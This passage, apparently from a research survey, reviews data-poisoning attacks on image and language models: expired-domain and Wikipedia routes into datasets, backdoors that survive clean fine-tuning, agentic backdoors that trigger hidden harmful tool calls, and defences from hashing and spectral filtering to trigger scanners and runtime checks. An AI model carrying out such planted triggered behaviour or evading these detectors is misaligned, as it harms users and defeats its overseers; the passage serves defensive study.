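In most poisoning experiments, including those of Souly and colleagues, the researchers add the poison to the training data themselves. The results therefore show how poison in a dataset affects the model, but not how much poison would get through the crawl and the filters.

### Expired addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways an outsider could place content in a well-known dataset without guessing which pages the crawler would take.

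Split-view poisoning affects image datasets that consist of links and captions. Publishers use this format because distributing billions of pictures would be expensive and could breach copyright, so each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, somebody else can register it and put different pictures at the old links. Carlini and colleagues chose the name "split-view" because the people who compiled the dataset and the people who download it later see different content. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied for $60 a year.

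Researchers registered some of the expired addresses, served no pictures, and counted the requests. In six months, people downloaded the datasets more than 800 times. They also replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of a dataset of about 400 million and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, even though the attacker couldn't change the captions.

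The second way uses Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but builders train on the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, and each snapshot permanently keeps whatever was on the page at the time. Because the schedule was predictable, an attacker could make an edit shortly before the snapshot, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. They estimated that an attacker could have got edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, and into between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other languages. The estimates don't account for account bans or limits on how fast people can edit, and the researchers didn't expect anyone to reach such rates in practice.

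### HalfLife and the comment section

Both methods need a dataset whose sources the attacker knows in advance. Graf and colleagues studied a more general case, in which an attacker leaves comments under other people's articles and hopes that a crawler picks some of them up. Their HalfLife analysis estimates how likely such comments are to end up in a training set. In simplified form, the calculation is

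share included = P(page accepts the comment) × P(crawler captures it) × P(text extraction keeps it) × P(filters keep it)

where each probability covers only comments that passed the previous step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all comments stay online, the crawler captures 20% of those, extraction keeps 80%, and the filters keep 5%. The share included is then 0.4%, so an attacker who wants 250 comments in the training set has to post 62,500.

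Graf and colleagues examined 372,883 pages with comment sections in a sample from Common Crawl, a free public web archive that many model builders use. About 23% had a form that seemed to accept comments without an account. This figure may overstate how many pages would keep such comments, because the researchers didn't post on real websites and so couldn't see which ones would have blocked or deleted them. Comments they posted on their own test copies of a popular blogging platform reached the text extracted from the pages.

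Quality filters score each page as a whole, so a short comment under a well-written article largely shares the article's score. When the researchers had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, the share that survived didn't rise significantly.

They conclude that enough comments could get through the filters to exceed the amounts of poison that earlier experiments needed, mainly because so many pages accept comments. This seems plausible for an attacker who can post at very large scale. But the estimate relies on one openly published set of filters and uses Common Crawl as a stand-in for AI companies' crawlers. Those companies' private filters may keep much more or much less.

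Advertisements proved a poor route into training sets. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in archived pages but no text advertisements, because these load through scripts that the crawler doesn't run.

Some builders now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which can also damage poison. Graf and colleagues tested this on roughly 300 documents of each of four kinds:

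| Planted content | What had to survive | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| Exact repetition of an instruction after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Fluent claims that one product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, but usually without the trigger, so a model could no longer learn to connect the two. Like a perplexity filter, rewriting therefore works well against odd strings but poorly against ordinary false statements.

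### What later training removes

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a language model on example conversations and often train it further on people's preferences between answers. Contaminated web data would matter much less if this later training on clean data removed the poison's effects.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this on models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, and then turned it into a chatbot with clean data. Three of the four attacks persisted:

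- making the model write gibberish after a trigger
- making it reveal its instructions after a trigger
- making it favour one product, or one false fact, without any trigger

Gibberish was the easiest to plant. It appeared in up to 100% of answers to prompts containing the trigger, and the attack persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

The fourth attack, which was supposed to make the models comply with harmful requests, failed because they hadn't learned the behaviour reliably even before the clean training. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after the clean training. That is a low bar for the product and fact comparisons, where poisoning made the attacker's preferred answer only somewhat more common.

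Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of the training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for a comparable open model, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that an edit could last until the snapshot in 6.5% of articles. Multiplying the two gives about 0.28%. But the attacker would poison that share of the tokens only by replacing the full text of roughly 400,000 articles, which editors would notice. The 0.001% needed to make a model output gibberish is much more plausible.

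Graf and colleagues got less persistent results when they planted claims that favoured one brand over another. They measured how much more often the model preferred the promoted brand than a clean model did, with 0.1% of tokens poisoned:

| Model size (parameters) | Increase after pretraining | Increase after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
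| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the two largest models. The figures are averages over only three pairs of brands, so the last two may not differ from zero.

### A harmful action that survived clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent carry out a harmful action on a user's computer when a trigger appears. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison. They then gave each model three stages of clean training, using example tasks, preferences between answers, and rewards for completing tasks correctly.

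The attack's success rate after all three stages was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest with the more effective of two kinds of trigger. With the other kind, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. The later training made little difference to the largest model, whose success rate was 92.0% after the first stage. Without the trigger, the poisoned models took the harmful action in at most 0.06% of attempts and did as well as clean models on normal tasks.

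The 92.7% doesn't mean that the agent misbehaved nine times out of ten. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if at least one contained the harmful action. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the measured rate would be

1 − (1 − p)^32

and a p of about 8% would be enough to reach 92.7%. The researchers justify this measure by pointing out that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. That is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but the figure isn't comparable with the success rates in earlier sections, most of which count single attempts.

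The attack also used about 500,000 poisoned documents at the 0.1% rate, far more than the 250 that were enough to make a model output gibberish. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, the weaker kind of trigger worked on 1.4% of requests. Hu and colleagues also added the documents after the filtering step.

These experiments leave open how model size affects persistence. The harmful action became more persistent in larger models, the brand preference less so, and Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase only when the planted behavior was revealing instructions. The difference may arise because clean training never involves the trigger but does change how a model answers ordinary questions, including those about brands. The largest model in any of these tests had 7 billion parameters, and current commercial models are probably far larger.

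Hu and colleagues recommend that builders prefer sources they trust, give anonymous web text less weight and screen the data. Since none of this guarantees clean data, they consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them. The operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky steps. These controls apply to the agent's actions, so they can work even if nobody knows the trigger.

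### Propaganda in a public web archive

Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly concerns propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish in enormous volumes, and many researchers suspect it targets AI systems as much as people. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, searched the Common Crawl archive for the network's pages. By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 pages from the English-language site, up from 37 a year earlier.

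This shows that the pages are in the archive, but not that a model has learned from them. DFRLab tried to test for learning by giving Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the opening of an article and checking whether it continued with the original text. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda pages existed, so the test couldn't show whether models have learned from Pravda.

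The model did reproduce, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta's filters may have removed those articles, or the model may have seen them too rarely to memorise them. Glassbridge, a Chinese-linked network, mostly failed to get its text into Common Crawl because its articles load through scripts and the crawler stored empty pages, as it had with the advertisements.

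Even the RT result shows only that the text was in the training data. A model can reproduce an article and still answer questions about its subject correctly, because it was also trained on other accounts. DFRLab's claim that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers goes further than its evidence. DFRLab also cites the 250-document result in support, but that result concerned a rare trigger, whereas propaganda competes with everything else written on the same topic. Propaganda is probably most effective on subjects that few other sources cover, or in languages with little text online.

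Propaganda is also easier to test for than a hidden trigger. It is public, needs no trigger, and affects anyone who asks about the topic, so testers can look for it by asking about that topic. Such questions would reveal a backdoor only if they happened to include the trigger. The propaganda networks are evidence that people with money and patience publish text partly for machines to read, but they don't show that anyone has planted a trigger this way.

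No public report appears to have confirmed that an outsider planted a trigger-based backdoor in a deployed model through its training data. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had used expired web addresses to poison two image datasets. In the smaller dataset, they found one suspicious address, which belonged to a reseller and returned advertisements. In the larger one, 175 million pictures had changed, but a sample of a few thousand addresses contained nothing malicious. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, since few companies let outsiders inspect their training data.

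### What each control at the source stops

Builders and publishers can block some routes before any filter reads the content:

| Control | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity hashes | Files that changed after the publisher recorded them | Poison that was there from the start |
| Delayed or randomised snapshots | Edits that moderators soon remove | Edits that moderators accept |
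| More weight for trusted sources | Poison on obscure or anonymous pages | Poison inside a trusted source |
| Separate treatment of comments | Text that visitors add to other people's pages | Articles on the attacker's own website |
| Agreement between several websites | A false claim on one site | The same claim on a network of sites |
| Write permissions on retrieval collections | Documents from strangers | Misuse of an authorised account |

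A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one pixel of a picture gives a different code. The dataset's publisher lists the code for every picture, and the download software discards any picture whose code doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues persuaded the publishers of six datasets to add hashes and built the check into the most popular download tool.

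The check stops split-view poisoning completely if the hashes date from before the attack, but it also discards many harmless pictures. Of 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes. Websites often resize and recompress pictures, so a strict check would have discarded 1.8 million mostly harmless ones. A more tolerant hash would keep them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match it. This loss of data may be one reason why three datasets published after the researchers' warning still had no hashes.

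For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each snapshot back and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors catch about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would leave 10 of every 100 in the snapshot instead of 50. Wikipedia could also copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. If editors take 2.5 hours to remove a bad edit, this protects about

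1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of the targeted articles, unless the attacker keeps restoring the edits from new accounts. Neither measure helps with a subtle falsehood that editors leave alone for months.

Weighting sources by trust changes how often each document is used in training. Suppose an attacker gets 1,000 poisoned anonymous comments into a collection, and the builder trains on only a fifth of all anonymous text. Training then includes about 200 of them, fewer than the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor, though the attacker could post more. Weighting can also strengthen an attack. Builders often repeat Wikipedia several times during training because they trust it, so a poisoned passage there is repeated too.

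Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the article above them. The extraction software could drop comments or filter them more strictly. It could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Dropping all comments would be simple but would remove useful discussions and answers. Website owners can require accounts and limit how fast people post. Since WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments in the sample, better default settings there could close many of the open comment forms.

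Another option is to trust a claim, or an image-caption pair, only if it appears on many websites. This would stop an attacker with one page, but a network like Pravda, which runs many sites, could still pass the test. The test would also reject a correct fact that only one specialist has published.

The operator of a retrieval collection decides who may add documents to it. A company could keep customers' messages separate from its staff manuals, so that questions about company policy never search the messages. It could also require a second person to approve each new document, which, like delaying a snapshot, allows time for review before the text is used. The operator of a tool that searches the open web can't control who publishes there, but can exclude a known propaganda site immediately, whereas a model already trained on the site's text may need further training.

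All these controls work better if the builder records each item's provenance, meaning where it came from and whether it has changed. If someone discovers that an account posted poisoned content, the builder can use the record to find everything else from that account and work out which models were trained on it. The record can't show that a document is true or harmless.

### Official guidance and legal duties

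The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

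The guidance adopts most of the controls that Carlini and colleagues proposed, including hashes, delayed snapshots and agreement between websites. It adds digital signatures, which show who made each change to a dataset, and a provenance log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Under the guidance, buyers should also ask suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known poison. A supplier can honestly certify this after little checking, so the certificate's usefulness depends on how thoroughly the supplier checked.

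The NSA and its partners acknowledge that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods for filtering data at web scale. For now, they advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it. A hospital training a small classifier can realistically follow this advice, but developers of large language models hardly can.

Two pieces of advice are poorly suited to backdoors. The first is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. Souly and colleagues' results, published five months later, suggest that this does little against a rare trigger. The second is to treat sudden changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack and gradual changes as normal drift, but a backdoor may not cause either.

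NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is also voluntary. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and gives builders, buyers and regulators a common vocabulary.

The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 10 requires their developers to manage training, validation and test data properly, which includes documenting how they collected the data and where it came from. The data must be as free of errors as possible for its purpose. Article 15(5) names data poisoning and requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to it. The Act doesn't prescribe hashes or any other technique.

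These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. A general-purpose language model isn't automatically a high-risk system, so the two articles affect web-scale pretraining mainly when somebody builds one into a high-risk system and has to account for the data it was trained on.

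## Detecting poisoned data and repairing poisoned models

Controls at the source keep some poison out, but a developer has to assume that some will get in. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, sort the remaining defences by when the developer applies them. Before training, the developer can look for suspicious items and remove them. During training, the developer can limit the poison's effect on the model. After training, the developer can examine or repair the model, which usually requires its weights and a small set of clean data. Each defence depends on an assumption about the poison and can fail if that assumption is wrong.

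### Activation clustering

Activation clustering looks for items that have the same label for different reasons. A poisoned sign classifier recognizes a genuine speed-limit sign by its appearance, but it gives a stop sign with a yellow square the same label because of the square. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that this difference should be visible in the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for each picture.

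This check happens before the final training run, but the developer must first train a network on the untrusted data. The developer then records the last hidden layer's activations for every training picture, compresses them to ten numbers per picture, and uses a standard algorithm to divide each class into two groups.

The algorithm always finds two groups, even in a clean class, so the developer has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. In Chen and colleagues' tests, clean classes split roughly evenly, or 70 to 30 at worst, while classes with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. A slower but more reliable check is to train a second network without the suspicious group and have it classify that group. If the group is labeled as speed-limit signs but the second network classifies most of it as stop signs, the group is probably poisoned.

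With 10% poison in a set of handwritten digits, the method sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on film reviews with 10%. These poison rates are high, and Chen and colleagues couldn't plant the traffic-sign backdoor at 10% or less, so their tests provide little evidence about attacks that need only a few dozen images.

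The two groups also don't separate well if the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). Clean-label poisoning causes a different problem. If the poisoned picture really shows a speed-limit sign, the second network will classify it as one, and the group will appear unpoisoned.

Some models also have weaknesses that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on such weaknesses and found that it couldn't distinguish sets of clean images from sets that also contained triggered ones. Many clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones.

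### Spectral signatures and SPECTRE

Instead of dividing a class into two groups, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave every item a suspicion score:

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

R(x) is the list of features that a trained network computes from item x, R̄ is the average of R over all items with the same label, and v is the direction in which those items' features vary most. Training on backdoored data strongly pushes the network to treat poisoned items differently, so their features may lie far from the average along v.

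Suppose ten pictures carry the label "speed limit" and have two features each. Four clean pictures are at (0, 1), four are at (0, −1), and two poisoned ones are at (10, 0). The average is (2, 0). The features vary most along the first axis, so v is (1, 0) and only the first feature counts:

score of each clean picture = (0 − 2)² = 4

score of each poisoned picture = (10 − 2)² = 64

The developer has to guess an upper limit for the number of poisoned items and removes 1.5 times as many from each class, starting with the highest scores. With a limit of two, this removes three pictures: both poisoned ones and one clean one. The developer then trains a new network on the rest.

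Tran and colleagues tested this filter on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 falsely labeled images added to one class. Before filtering, the attacks succeeded between 74% and 99.9% of the time. Afterwards, the success rates were within two percentage points of the rates at which a clean network misread the same images. In the worst case the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but these were too few to keep the backdoor working.

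The filter removes a lot of clean data. With a limit of 250 and no knowledge of which class is poisoned, the developer removes 375 images from each of ten classes. At most 250 of those 3,750 images are poisoned, so the filter also removes at least 7% of the clean images. Accuracy hardly fell in these tests, but a developer with little data might not be able to spare that many images.

The filter becomes less reliable as the poison becomes rarer. Tran and colleagues proved that it works if

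squared distance between the clean and poisoned averages ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction and ε is the share of the class that is poisoned. At 5% poison, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and at 0.1% about 77. The filter can work at smaller distances too, but without this guarantee.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, tested the spectral filter against a single-pixel trigger that succeeded 63% of the time with 125 poisoned images. Between about 64 and 256 poisoned images, the attack worked, but the filter removed clean images instead of poisoned ones and made the backdoor stronger.

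This can happen because the direction in which a class varies most may be unrelated to the poison. Suppose photographs of speed-limit signs have a standard deviation of 10 in a feature related to daylight and 1 in a second feature, where the poison is shifted by 5. The spectral score mostly measures daylight. SPECTRE estimates the spread of the clean data with statistical methods that tolerate some poison, then rescales the features so that the clean data has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Daylight then no longer dominates the score, and the poison is five standard deviations from the clean average.

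SPECTRE removed the single-pixel backdoor at every poison count tested. Against a harder version of the attack, it left 30 of 250 poisoned images in the data. That may be too few for a trigger that needs about 64 images to work, but the visible patch in Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests needed only 20. SPECTRE also requires an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, and its guarantee assumes that clean features follow a bell curve. The real features often didn't, so Hayase and colleagues had to choose carefully which ones to keep.

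Spectral scores also work on features from other kinds of models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code. Every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

### Word counts, LLM judges and paraphrasing

A word-frequency test compares how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one. If a word occurs 500 times in the suspect dataset and twice in an equally large trusted one, the ratio is 250, and the developer can inspect or remove the examples that contain it. The test assumes that the poison uses unusual words and that the two datasets contain the same kind of text.

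Draganov and colleagues tried this test on a conventional backdoor dataset whose trigger was an odd inserted word. It flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones. It flagged nothing in another published dataset, whose poison didn't depend on unusual words.

An LLM judge can assess meaning as well as vocabulary. Draganov and colleagues' basic judge read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes, and removed every example in the dataset that matched one. It caught all the poison in the conventional backdoor dataset, but it also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, which would be about 4,000 false alarms in a set of 52,000 examples. A judge given a description of the attack, which few developers will have in advance, caught every poisoned example in four other datasets and wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of the clean ones.

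Paraphrasing every example can destroy odd strings, but it doesn't detect poisoned data. When Graf and colleagues tested it on web pages, it destroyed such strings, but most fluent claims survived. The developer also has to pay for a model to rewrite the whole dataset, and that model may add its own mistakes.

These filters can miss most of a poisoned dataset. In Draganov and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer* experiments, a poisoned dataset kept its effect through eleven data-level defences, including activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE. None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned data. The basic versions of those filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so they were not really distinguishing poisoned data from clean data.

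The one partial exception was a classifier trained on labeled samples of the actual poison, which stopped the attack for one of four subjects, but a real defender wouldn't have such samples. In the main tests the whole dataset was poisoned, which a dishonest supplier could arrange but a stranger on the internet could not. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless but didn't test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

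### Training 100 models and letting them vote

A developer can also limit the effect of poison without finding it. The developer divides the data into, say, 100 parts, trains a separate model on each part, and uses whichever answer gets the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part based only on that item, so adding an item doesn't move the others, and each poisoned item can change only one model.

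Suppose a picture gets 70 votes for "stop", 20 for "speed limit" and 10 for other signs. At worst, each poisoned item turns one "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 24 poisoned items, the count is

votes for "stop" = 70 − 24 = 46

votes for "speed limit" = 20 + 24 = 44

and the result is still "stop". A 25th item could produce a tie. In general, k poisoned items can't change the result if

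k < (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

This guarantee holds whether or not the trigger is visible, the labels are correct, or anyone suspects an attack. It assumes only that few enough items are poisoned and that the models share nothing poisoned. If all 100 models start from the same backdoored model that someone downloaded, they can all vote the wrong way.

The guarantee applies to one answer at a time. A picture that splits the models 45 to 40 is safe from only two poisoned items. Even a unanimous vote of 100 models protects against no more than 49. This is how the limit compares with attacks described earlier:

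| Attack | Poisoned items used | Covered by a 70 to 20 vote of 100 models? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patch with false labels, CIFAR-10 | 20 | Yes |
| Film reviews that never name the trigger phrase | 50 | No |
| Hidden trigger with correct labels, two ImageNet classes | 100 | No |
| Rare trigger in language-model pretraining | 250 | No |

Protecting against 250 poisoned items would take at least 501 models if they all agree, or just over 1,000 if they split 70% to 20%.

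The developer has no guarantee above the limit, but the attack may still fail. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly over 100 parts, each model trains on two or three of them. Souly and colleagues couldn't reliably plant their backdoor with 100 documents, so two or three would probably have no effect. But if an attack depends on the share of poisoned data, splitting the dataset doesn't weaken it in the same way, because each part has about the same poison rate as the whole.

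The main drawback is lower accuracy. If 100 models split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each learns from 500, or 50 per class. These models make many more mistakes than one trained on all the images, and voting corrects only some of them. Using more models raises the possible protection but leaves each with even less data.

Training needn't take much more computation than usual, because 100 runs on a hundredth of the data each add up to roughly one full run. But every answer requires running all 100 models, which takes about 100 times as much computation as running one. The method is hardly practical for language models. Each copy would learn from only 1% of the text, and 100 copies would rarely write the same paragraph, so it isn't clear what they would vote on.

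### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Someone who downloads a model often can't inspect its training data. If the model is an image classifier, they can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign other pictures to that class. Suppose a model has ten classes, and this takes about 100 altered pixels for every class except "speed limit", which takes only nine. That class probably has a backdoor, and the nine pixels are probably close to the trigger.

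Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Hayase and colleagues note that such defences fail if the trigger changes a large part of the picture, as faint overlays do.

The search is much harder in a language model because the model has no short list of possible answers and the trigger could be any sequence of words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient-based methods in one public competition recovered only about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that picked sentences at random.

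Newer scanners therefore look for side effects of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three:

- The trigger dominates the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect the next word.
- The model tends to reproduce text that it memorised from the poisoned data, sometimes including the trigger.
- Parts or variations of the trigger often set off the backdoor too.

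The last of these makes the search easier because the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the planted behaviour.

Microsoft's scanner gets the model to output memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these side effects. It works without prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models.

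The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 models, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 21%. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models. The scanner also needs the model's files, which customers of a closed service don't have. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

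The scanner can't rank a trigger that never appears in the memorised text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responded to a topic and tone instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the idea behind the extraction step, not the complete scanner, but it suggests that the scanner could easily miss such triggers.

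### Reading the weights and looping the answers

Running a suspicious model can be risky, so Khilar tried to find triggers without running it. The method compares the model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from and measures how strongly the changes affect each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning always affects some tokens more than others, so the method also needs about five clean fine-tuned models as a baseline. A token that scores far above the baseline may belong to the trigger.

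The method's highest-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The method flagged two of six clean models at first, and none after a correction for the overall size of the changes. It failed against attackers who knew about the test.

It may also not work on larger models. Khilar cites earlier weight-based detectors whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

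A customer who can only send prompts to a model has fewer options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each answer back to the model as the next prompt to try to find the trigger by chance. Across six backdoored models, this found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% from repeating the same prompt. Looping raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,185 clean rounds.

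If the rounds were independent and found triggers at the average rate, 137 rounds would have a 95% chance of finding a trigger, but also about a 21% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a clean model. Rates varied widely, and neither method found anything in one of the six models, so a tester who finds nothing can't conclude that the model is clean.

| Method | What the tester needs | Detections | False alarms |
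|---|---|---|---|
| Search of memorised text | The model's files | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Comparison of weights | The weights, the original model and clean fine-tuned models | A trigger token in 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Answers fed back as prompts | Permission to use the model | 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of clean rounds |

The rates come from different models and attacks, so they don't show which method is best.

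### Behavioural audits and internal activations

An auditor can also question a model and check its answers for signs of poisoning. Draganov and colleagues used another language model as the judge. With the simple version of their poison, which worked without a trigger, direct questions exposed a problem in 100% of the evaluations. The judge also flagged 30% of the evaluations of a clean model, so a positive result would need a second check.

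Direct questions were much less effective on the triggered version, presumably because they didn't contain the trigger. An automated tool that held longer conversations with the models could barely tell either version from the clean model.

A model's internal activations can reveal a trigger even if its answer does not. A probe is a simple classifier that reads these activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Some of these probes were built from examples that didn't contain the trigger. Researchers had deliberately backdoored the models for the experiment. Such a probe has to run while the model is in use, because there is nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger.

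*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined where such a signal comes from in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more specific features, separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers chose the features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which requires knowing the trigger. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the language switch, so turning them off would not repair the model.

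### Repairing a model

The most thorough repair is to remove the poisoned data and retrain the model from scratch, provided the developer has found enough of the poison. Retraining may take hours for a small classifier, but for a large language model it could mean repeating the most expensive part of development.

If the developer knows which items are poisoned, correcting their labels can be faster than retraining from scratch. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their true labels and continued training the model on them. This took 14 passes through the corrected digits, while retraining took 80 passes through the full dataset. The error rate for each digit class fell from about a third to at most 1.6%.

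Other repairs don't require finding the poisoned data. Fine-pruning removes units that stay inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses some of them, and then trains the remaining network on clean data. Chen and colleagues object that pruning lowers accuracy and that trusted data can be expensive to collect. Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair removes no units, but it also needs trusted data.

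For language models, *BackFlush* (2026) reports that repair cut attack success rates from between 95% and 99% to under 1%, for triggers made of typing errors, repeated words, phrases or patterns. Perplexity on text was about 6 after this repair. Another version left success rates of 1% to 4% and a perplexity of 10 to 14, so the model had become noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

Ordinary safety training is less dependable. Microsoft cites earlier Anthropic experiments in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions a more targeted kind of training that removed backdoors more effectively and didn't require knowing the trigger, but cautions that this doesn't guarantee a clean model.

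Finding the trigger doesn't show where to repair the model either. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had revealed the trigger, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the backdoor didn't depend on the changes to those weights.

Researchers can easily measure whether a repair worked because they planted the trigger themselves. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only how much accuracy the model lost in the repair. Reconstructing the trigger therefore helps the developer test the repair, even if the repair method doesn't require it.

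### Checks while the model is in use

Some services already use a small draft model to speed up a large one. The draft model suggests the next few words, and the large model accepts or rejects them. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the acceptance rate to detect backdoors. A clean draft model can't predict the planted behaviour well, so the acceptance rate falls when someone enters the trigger.

In the main tests, only 0.0% to 0.3% of triggered queries had acceptance rates in the normal range. Clean queries with short answers caused most of the false alarms, probably because a few rejected words lower the acceptance rate more in a short answer. The method assumes that the draft model is clean. If both models learned the same backdoor, for instance because the developer trained them on the same poisoned data, they would agree on triggered queries and the acceptance rate would look normal.

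Agents need a different check, because a backdoor can change their actions without changing the answers users see. In the *SilentCall* experiments, the user got the same answer with or without the trigger, but with the trigger the agent also made a hidden tool call. The trigger was an ordinary cue in the agent's instructions, so nobody could filter it out without knowing what it was. The defences in *SilentCall* therefore inspect the tool calls.

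An agent asked to summarise a report has to read one file, but has no reason to send data to an outside address. A rule that allows the agent only to read that file blocks any attempt to send data, whatever caused it. Hu and colleagues recommend controls on agents that follow the same idea.

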